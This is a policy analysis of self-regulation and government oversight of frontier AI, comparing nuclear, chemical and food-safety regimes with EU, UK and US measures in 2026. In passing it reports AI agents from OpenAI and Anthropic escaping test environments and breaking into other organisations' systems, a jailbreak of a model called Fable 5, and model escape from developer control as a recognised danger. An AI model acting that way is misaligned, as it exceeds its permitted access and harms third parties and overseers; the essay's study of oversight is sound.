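For decades, every US nuclear operator has belonged to the industry's private safety institute. Camacho, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant is still a member. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told him that the institute's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This suggests that an industry can sometimes inspect itself more thoroughly than the state would.

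The United States has had no comparable accident since Three Mile Island, which is some evidence that safety improved. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years before that accident, by Wallace's count, and have run for more than 4,000 since. At the earlier rate, there would have been about ten more accidents. But a rate based on one accident is very rough, and the commission tightened its own rules during the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute. The record also leaves out near misses, such as the one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

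The system now faces its first serious refusals. Only one of nine new nuclear companies has joined the institute, according to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*. Scott Morris, a former commission official, attributes this to businesses questioning any expense that does not directly help them make money.

Meanwhile, the commission has become weaker. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* found that Trump had fired one of its commissioners and that more than 400 people had left since he returned to office, with especially heavy losses among reactor safety staff. If utilities cooperated with the institute partly because they feared the commission, companies should find it easier to refuse the institute now that the commission is weaker. The start-ups' behaviour fits that explanation, but it also fits Morris's.

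AI developers resemble the utilities of 1979 in some ways. There are few of them, and a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all. But the utilities hardly competed, because regulation gave most of them captive customers, so they could share their best methods without losing business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same people, and each has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. The utilities also joined after their accident had made the dangers of carelessness plain to everyone.

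### Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions

The chemical industry also had a disaster in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of chemical companies in the United States fell sharply, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

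In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care and required every member to join. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices between them. Members had to work on reducing pollution, for example, but chose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association, but nobody checked them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for failing to meet the codes.

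*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, tested whether members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Membership in Responsible Care rose from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

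King and Lenox made two adjustments to keep the comparison fair. Some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, so they weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, and gave more weight to those with a lower threshold. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They also estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than that, whatever its total.

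By these measures, the companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members in any of the statistical models. In the simpler models, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak.

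Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The fall sped up after 1990 because non-members improved faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and officials to the companies outside it. If so, the programme helped reduce emissions by making non-members look bad, though its founders didn't intend this.

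The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. Toxic releases are only one of the things the codes covered, so members might have done better on worker safety or accidents.

Still, the finding fits what economists would predict. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses how such programmes fail. In adverse selection, the worst companies join because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. In moral hazard, companies join and then make little effort because nobody can see what they do. Such programmes also suffer from free-riding, as pollution agreements do.

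The industry later accepted outside checks. In 2002, a spokesman responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now required third parties to verify compliance (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). The trade journalist Nick Basta found it remarkable that what may have begun as a way to avoid regulation now had mandatory compliance and auditing. King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, so they cannot be used to judge whether the audits worked. King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes often use third parties to check compliance and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

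The Joint Commitment already includes outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked for its first decade. But like Responsible Care, it lets companies set their own standards and specifies no penalty. The signatories may also struggle to punish one another, because competition law often limits the penalties that rivals can agree on. The chemical industry had an advantage that AI developers lack, because the law required its members to report their emissions and outsiders could eventually find out that the programme was not working.

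### Do companies keep promises made under threat?

The five regimes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a threat. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked for that effect within a single area of law. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked when facilities that had promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance.

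Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Inspections and threats had opposite effects here, although officials often treat them as parts of the same policy. Regular inspection may help because a manager who expects a visit has a reason to finish the work, and because competitors face the same scrutiny. A company that signs up only to escape punishment has what it wanted once it signs, and may then do as little as it can.

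For AI, the result favours regular testing by CAISI over warnings like Jeffrey Kessler's. It should also worry anyone relying on the promises Anthropic made to get its models back, though the threat behind those promises remains. But inspectors could check the factories against the Clean Air Act, and there is no equivalent federal law for frontier models.

The result may instead reflect differences that existed between the companies before any threat. Those that promise to police themselves without being threatened are probably the ones that care most about compliance. Those that wait for a threat may be less committed, and might have done no better without one. Short and Toffel's companion study is consistent with this. According to strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, self-policing can help companies with good records but is unlikely to improve those with a history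 of violations. A threat may still be the only way to get anything from the second group.

### What the stronger regimes share

| Regime | Power behind it | Participation | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | The president can block or undo a purchase | 347 filings in 2025, with thousands of possible deals unreported | Nine presidential decisions on 2,263 notices in ten years |
| Engineered food | The FDA can act against unsafe food | Almost all developers | 184 consultations by April 2019, with no comparison group |
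| Food recalls | The FDA can order a recall | Almost all companies | No orders in more than 1,500 recalls, but some long delays |
| Nuclear institute | The NRC can close a plant | Every utility, but one of nine start-ups | No second Three Mile Island |
| Responsible Care to 1996 | No outside penalty for ignoring the codes | About a tenth of firms, with a third of facilities | Members improved no faster than others |

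These regimes seem to work best when someone outside the company knows enough to judge it. The institute sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and food officials can test a suspect product. Responsible Care relied solely on its members' self-reports for its first decade. King and Lenox concluded that a programme may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", and the nuclear case suggests that one body can inspect while another punishes.

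Companies in the stronger regimes also know roughly what will lead the state to act against them. A food company knows that salmonella will lead to a recall, and a foreign buyer knows that clearance will protect it if it tells the truth. This is probably why officials so rarely need to use their powers. AI developers had no comparable guidance in June 2026.

High participation doesn't by itself show that a voluntary framework works, as the FDA's consultations demonstrate. Even if every AI developer submits its models for testing, the framework will succeed only if the tests find problems and someone fixes them.

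All these comparisons are skewed because companies choose whether to join. Suppose an industry has 100 careful companies, with two violations a year each, and 100 careless ones, with ten each. If 80 of the careful companies and only 20 of the careless ones join a programme, members will average 3.6 violations and non-members 8.4. The programme will look effective even if it has changed nobody's behaviour. The same problem affects the scores for AI companies' 2023 promises, where members of the Frontier Model Forum did much better than other companies.

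Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier, so members could have had higher emissions than non-members even if the programme worked. King and Lenox dealt with this partly by measuring how much each company improved. But members may have improved at a different rate from non-members even without the programme, and adjusting for size or past pollution can't fully rule this out.

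When every company joins, self-selection can't skew the results, but there are no non-members left to compare with. The nuclear start-ups that have stayed out of the institute could provide that comparison. But there are only a handful of them, and their reactors are new and mostly small, so it could take decades to learn from their safety records whether membership would have made a difference.

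## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom combine voluntary rules with state power?

The European Union and the United Kingdom are closer comparisons for US AI policy than nuclear reactors or soybeans, because they deal with many of the same developers, and often the same models, as the United States. The EU has made its main safety duties compulsory but lets companies choose how to show that they comply, while the UK relies almost entirely on voluntary agreement.

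### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All these companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical or biological attacks, cyber attacks and loss of control over a model. They must have outside experts test these models, monitor them after release and report serious incidents.

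The stricter duties cover roughly the models that Americans call frontier models. According to the European Commission, the law presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can usually work out for themselves whether they have crossed that threshold, whereas the American threshold is secret.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. About three weeks earlier, the Commission published a Code of Practice drafted by thirteen independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code adds no duties to those in the Act. A company that signs it can rely on it to show it complies with the law. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, then concentrates on checking whether the company follows the code.

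A company that declines to sign the code must show another way that it obeys the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works. A company can sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefits of the others. It can withdraw its signature at any time.

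Signing the code gives a company only partial legal protection. The Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow official European technical standards. The Commission can still fine a signatory that breaks the law, but it must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

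Some people doubted from the start that the code was voluntary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Two lawyers at William Fry also questioned how voluntary it was, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

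The accusation is weak against the code, because companies have a lawful alternative to signing and the Commission has a good reason to question non-signatories more closely. It would be stronger if officials used extra requests to punish companies for not signing, but no public evidence suggests that they have. Companies do have to comply with the Act itself, as with any law.

### From a request for documents to a recall

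The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can use four main powers:

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Several rounds of requests since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | None announced |
| 93 | Require a company to obey the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
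| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay these powers to enforce the Act against model developers. Companies that heard only that the EU had delayed the AI Act could easily have missed this.

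A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a misleading answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can ask to examine the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows officials to demand a model's weights and source code, or even the same access as the developer's employees. Officials can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record their tests. American agencies can demand none of this under Trump's order.

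Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it can fine a company that refuses. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet would exceed €9 billion.

Article 93 is less precise about withdrawal than about milder measures. The Commission may require a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It may order a model's withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate", without having to meet that condition. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence. Still, a developer can't tell from the text how dangerous a model has to be before the Commission may order its withdrawal.

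The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting any measure. If the developer offers a commitment to reduce a risk, the Commission can make it binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Anthropic's promises of June 2026 became conditions in a similar way, but the Commerce Department made no such declaration.

Even the Commission's declaration is not permanent. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings that could lead to a fine if a company breaks its commitments or gave false information, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. That last ground resembles the Commerce Department's right to act "should circumstances change", but is narrower because the change must concern the model's risk.

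### What a company can do in its defence

The Act gives model developers the procedural rights in an older EU product safety law, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* sets out. Under that law, officials must give exact reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In an emergency they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

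A company that may face a fine has more time, because the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. An earlier draft allowed 14 days, which CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called disproportionately tight. The company receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the evidence in full if they agree to keep it secret.

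The Commission could move faster in an urgent case. The procedural regulation lets it keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. The 21-day period does not apply to such a ban.

A developer might challenge the urgent power. The Commission wrote the regulation under provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and fine proceedings, so the developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power to ban products. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. No court has considered the question.

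Companies can challenge any Commission decision under the Act before the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows the court to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A ban stays in force during the case unless the company persuades the judges to suspend it, so a developer could lose months of European sales before winning, as it could in the United States. But European judges could consider whether the danger justified the ban, which American judges have little power to consider in an export control case.

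### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Companies that stayed out of the talks therefore received extra attention, but they had also failed to publish summaries that the law requires.

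On 11 September a journalist asked Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments. Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This was also a background threat, but unlike Jeffrey Kessler's remark about "tools", it concerned companies that might have broken a published law.

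OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

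A legal duty to report is evidently not enough if the company has not noticed a problem or if officials must rely on its account. The Commission is therefore building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. But the AI Office may struggle to use its powers fully. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

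By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, though it might wait until January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission took four months from its first day of enforcement to reach this stage, while the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order about a day after Amazon's warning.

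The slower pace gives a company time to correct mistakes. The urgent procedure is for dangers that cannot wait, but nobody knows how quickly the Commission could use it.

The companies also have a possible defence. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still show a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the EU's binding rules have a large gap, because an agent that breaks into another company during a test can do as much damage as one that customers are using.

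### Who signed, and what happened to them

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed any of it. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta has continued to launch models since then. In October 2026 it released Muse Spark Open with open weights but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-weight models, but not for those that pose systemic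 risk. The Commission could order Meta to stop offering such a model in Europe, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

No fine or formal case against Meta under the AI Act is publicly known, which suggests that a large company can decline the code and keep its products on the market. Refusing may still have had consequences for Meta. It may have answered many requests for information, which are usually confidential.

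xAI's partial signature means that it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Its Grok model has also been at the centre of a formal EU investigation since January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X. But the Commission opened that case under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, seven months before it could enforce the AI Act against model developers. The case is therefore not a penalty for signing only one chapter, and signing the other two would not have prevented it.

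The two developers closest to formal proceedings under the AI Act both signed the entire code. Signing has not protected them from investigation, and probably should not have, since their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. So far, what a company's models did seems to have mattered more than whether it signed. There is little evidence after only four months, and this pattern may change once the Commission sets its first fine and has to decide how much weight to give a signature.

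### Britain's institute has no power to insist

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. It can't compel a developer to hand over a model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early access to their models in June 2023. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, when the government launched the institute, a larger group of companies agreed to government testing.

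The companies were slow to keep these promises. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Access then improved, and by the end of 2024 the institute had joined its American counterpart in testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026 it was among the groups that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

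In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. TIME reported that Google DeepMind had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it to the public. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The institute had no legal remedy in either dispute, and a developer that gave it late access or none risked only criticism.

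Companies mainly gain free, expert testing. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the same month that a universal jailbreak found by government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards. A company can also tell customers and regulators elsewhere that a respected government body has examined its model.

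Some British laws could affect an AI company, but none was written to take a dangerous frontier model off the market. Ministers can block takeovers on national security grounds. Like the US Commerce Department, they can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence for technology that might serve certain military purposes, but this would hardly affect an American model that runs on American servers. The Online Safety Act lets the regulator Ofcom ask a court to block an online service, but that law is about illegal content and the protection of children, not a model's ability to find software flaws.

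The Labour government promised in July 2024 to put binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Parliament does not appear to have passed such a law. The promise may still have put mild pressure on companies to cooperate, since refusing all testing would have strengthened the case for legislation.

The institute still gained more access to models, although Britain could not credibly threaten to withdraw one from the market. This is good evidence that a government can get companies to submit models for testing by being useful to them. It is weaker evidence that Britain could manage without any powers, because the same companies were also dealing with the US and the EU and may have wanted to appear responsible to all three. This kind of cooperation also lets the institute examine a model without giving it any say over the model's release.

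### Four differences between the systems

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is refusal lawful? | Yes for the code, no for the duties in the Act | Yes | Yes for the voluntary review, no for an export order |
| Is the standard published? | Yes, but with no clear threshold for a recall | No binding standard exists | No, the framework is unpublished and the threshold is secret |
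| Who can order withdrawal? | The Commission | Nobody under a law made for frontier models | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Who can review the order? | The Court of Justice of the European Union | The ordinary courts, if ministers used some other power | Federal courts, on limited grounds |

The EU gives developers the clearest idea in advance of what officials expect, but they also have the most to do there. Britain gives them the most freedom to refuse. In the United States they can refuse the review as freely as in Britain, but the government can stop their products much faster than the European Commission has so far shown it can.

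The three governments' powers also differ in geographic reach. If the Commission withdrew a model under Article 93, the company could keep selling it outside the EU. When the Commerce Department acted in June, British and European customers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, and neither the UK nor the EU had a formal say.

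## What are the objections to governing by threat, and what would meet them?

The main argument for the American approach is speed. The Commerce Department cut off customers worldwide from Fable 5 in a few hours, while the European Commission took four months to get close to its first formal proceedings. Critics answer that officials can use a fast, informal power against the wrong company or for the wrong reason, and that outsiders have little chance of finding out.

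### The case for threats

*Agency Threats*, by the law professor Tim Wu (2011), argued that threats can work better than rules when an industry is changing quickly. Officials who write a rule too early may put mistakes into law that last for years. If they wait, companies will decide how the industry works without anyone speaking for the public. Wu favoured a middle course, in which officials use speeches, warning letters and private meetings to say what they want and what may happen if they don't get it. They can make a threat in a day and usually withdraw it if they turn out to be wrong. He thought threats were much harder to justify in a settled industry, where the facts are clearer.

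Frontier AI fits Wu's description well. On 12 June officials did not know how much further someone could push the Fable 5 jailbreak, and no statute set out how to respond. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quotes a comment that export controls were "the closest thing to pulling the plug" that the government had.

The administration also has economic reasons for avoiding a general law. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

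The bills now before Congress partly support the worry that statutes are slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act, a draft House bill, would take effect only after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would give officials 180 days just to write its basic rules.

Statutes can also go out of date. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Officials could raise that figure, but the summary lists no power to lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover them.

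### Does uncertainty justify a threat?

Jerry Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, replied that Wu had overlooked some options. Officials who lack facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or use existing emergency procedures for urgent rules. If they know too little to write a good rule, they probably also know too little to make a good threat, and a bad threat does damage because companies obey it. Brito's deeper objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that people can plan only if the government announces in advance how it will use its powers.

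Wu and Brito disagree about one case that resembles the events of June 2026. In 2004 Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech asking internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The FCC had written no rule requiring this. It then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Within weeks, Madison River settled for $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Wu counted the episode as a success. Brito pointed out that when the much larger Comcast challenged a similar FCC order, a court held in 2010 that the commission had no authority to issue it.

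Both could be right, since Powell may have had a good policy without the power to impose it. But Madison River settled before any judge could rule on whether he had that power, and Brito thinks the rest of the industry took the settlement as a warning. Anthropic likewise negotiated instead of suing, and OpenAI limited its next launch when officials asked.

Brito's other main example is weaker because the officials were responding to a real danger. He describes a company that sold sets of tiny magnets as desk toys, and argues that threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission put it out of business. The company closed even though it had added warnings and worked with officials on a voluntary recall. However, children had swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines.

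His point about the missing options is strong for the months before June. CAISI had been testing frontier models since 2024, so the Commerce Department had time to say what kind of result would lead it to restrict one. Slow procedure is a poor excuse, because Congress exempted most export rules from the usual public comment requirement. The point is less convincing for 12 June itself. An agency can spend months studying clothing labels without much risk, but a flaw in a powerful hacking tool may require action before a workshop can be held.

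Wu's argument has limits too. He was defending warnings about future action, so his argument covers the phone calls to Amodei and Jeffrey Kessler's testimony, but not the letter that forced Fable 5 offline. According to Brito, Wu also presumed that officials abuse threats when they use them to avoid explicit limits set by Congress. His case also weakens as officials learn more. By December they had a finished framework and six more months of experience with these models, so they had less reason to improvise threats than they had in June.

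### A standard that companies cannot read

Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who once served in the Trump administration, thought the June order would create an involuntary licensing system. Three weeks later, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. One of his main complaints was that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. In his view, even the officials did not seem to know which safety practices would make them comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

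In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball also argued that developers find this so expensive because they depend on the few months after a release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. A company can plan around a 30-day review much more easily than one that ends when officials feel reassured.

Officials have a good reason to keep some of the standard secret. If they published their tests, developers could train models to pass them without making the models safer, and foreign hackers might learn which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. But these risks justify keeping only the tests secret. A university keeps its exam papers secret and still publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure. The government could publish the kinds of ability it looks for, the length of each stage of the review and the findings that would lead it to ask for a delay. In October,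 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it, and the government could answer both questions without helping an attacker.

The FRONTIER Act gives one example of published criteria. Its emergency power requires an imminent risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One qualifying danger is help with a cyber weapon that is "not otherwise publicly available".

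Nobody can calculate the chance that a jailbreak will cause $1 billion of damage, so officials would still have to use their judgment. But the bill's wording about public availability would have helped in June, because it would have made Anthropic's claim that other models could do everything in Amazon's report central to the case for withdrawal. Government testers could have checked that claim within days.

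### Licensing without a vote in Congress

The Center for American Progress argues that Trump has taken control of the release of frontier models "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". In its view, the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the models are released to everyone else.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published soon after the June order, adds that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. A voluntary review is much harder to challenge because it imposes no requirement that a company could contest in court. If companies treat it as compulsory anyway, the administration gets most of the effect of a licensing law without persuading Congress or a judge.

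Defenders can reply that a developer may still release a model without asking anyone, and that the government is not to blame for every company's caution. This reply would be more persuasive if Kessler had not linked export controls to companies that bypass the review. It also leaves open how a company could safely find out whether it is free to refuse.

Some critics who call the system de facto licensing want to reform it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

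The override would be the weakest of these protections. Congress generally has to pass a law to cancel an executive decision, and the president who supported the restriction could veto that law. Congress would have more control if each restriction expired after a fixed period unless both chambers voted to extend it.

Senator Adam Schiff of California has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. His office announced the bill on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The bill would answer the complaint that Congress never agreed to licensing, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks governments should not license AI models at all.

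An agency with the power to approve a product can also block it by doing nothing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, addresses this with a deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to certain models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

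That rule protects companies from delay at some risk to everyone else. Lapses in government funding have paused the deadlines for foreign investment reviews. If the deadline for testing a model were not paused during a similar lapse, a developer could release a dangerous model because the testers had been sent home. A better rule might let the agency ask a judge for more time.

### Favouritism and punishment

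The Center for American Progress describes three ways officials could abuse a secret review. They could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release.

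There is no evidence that officials have done any of this. The nearest thing to evidence of punishment comes from Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, in which one court found unlawful retaliation and another upheld the government's action. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, even Ball, who follows these matters closely, could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or an extreme form of caution about national security. This uncertainty is also a problem for honest officials, because they have no good way to show that they acted fairly.

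Removing all discretion would cause other problems. A rule that withdrew every jailbroken model would treat everyone alike but take almost every model off the market. The more promising remedy is to let officials decide but make them explain and defend their decisions.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how this might work:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
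2. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.
3. Each order states the reasons for it, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Once the company has met the conditions or the danger has passed, the Secretary must end the order.
4. The company can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to federal court in Washington.
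5. Congress receives a copy of every order.

This procedure might not have kept Fable 5 online, since the June controls lasted 18 days and the bill allows 45 on a preliminary finding. But Anthropic would have known from the first day what it had to do to end them. Lutnick would also have struggled to make Anthropic account for everyone who had received Mythos as a condition of restoring Fable 5, unless he could connect that demand to the danger in his finding.

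Anthropic wants a judge involved before the government acts. It has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on roughly the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

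Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused that much harm. The power could still be useful, because the judge would be assessing future risk, and judges can act within hours in an emergency. But a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh a company's account of a jailbreak against an agency's, perhaps with secret evidence. Anthropic has good reason to want this protection after its recent experience, but it also has an obvious interest in a rule that would make it harder for the government to stop its products.

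### Rules written with the largest developers

According to Just Security, the leading developers may gain from the system that threatens them. The article borrows the idea of a chokepoint from political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A chokepoint is a place in a network, such as a payment system, that others must pass through, so whoever controls it can reward friends, punish enemies and set rules. In the June order, the chokepoint is early access to the best models.

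The order directs officials to design the review with AI developers and mentions no other group. It does not define a trusted partner or specify how long partners may have a model to themselves. Leading developers could therefore help decide who gets the newest technology, while smaller companies wait for it. Just Security cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves to become trusted partners. The advice is sensible, but companies that can afford lobbyists in Washington are better placed to follow it.

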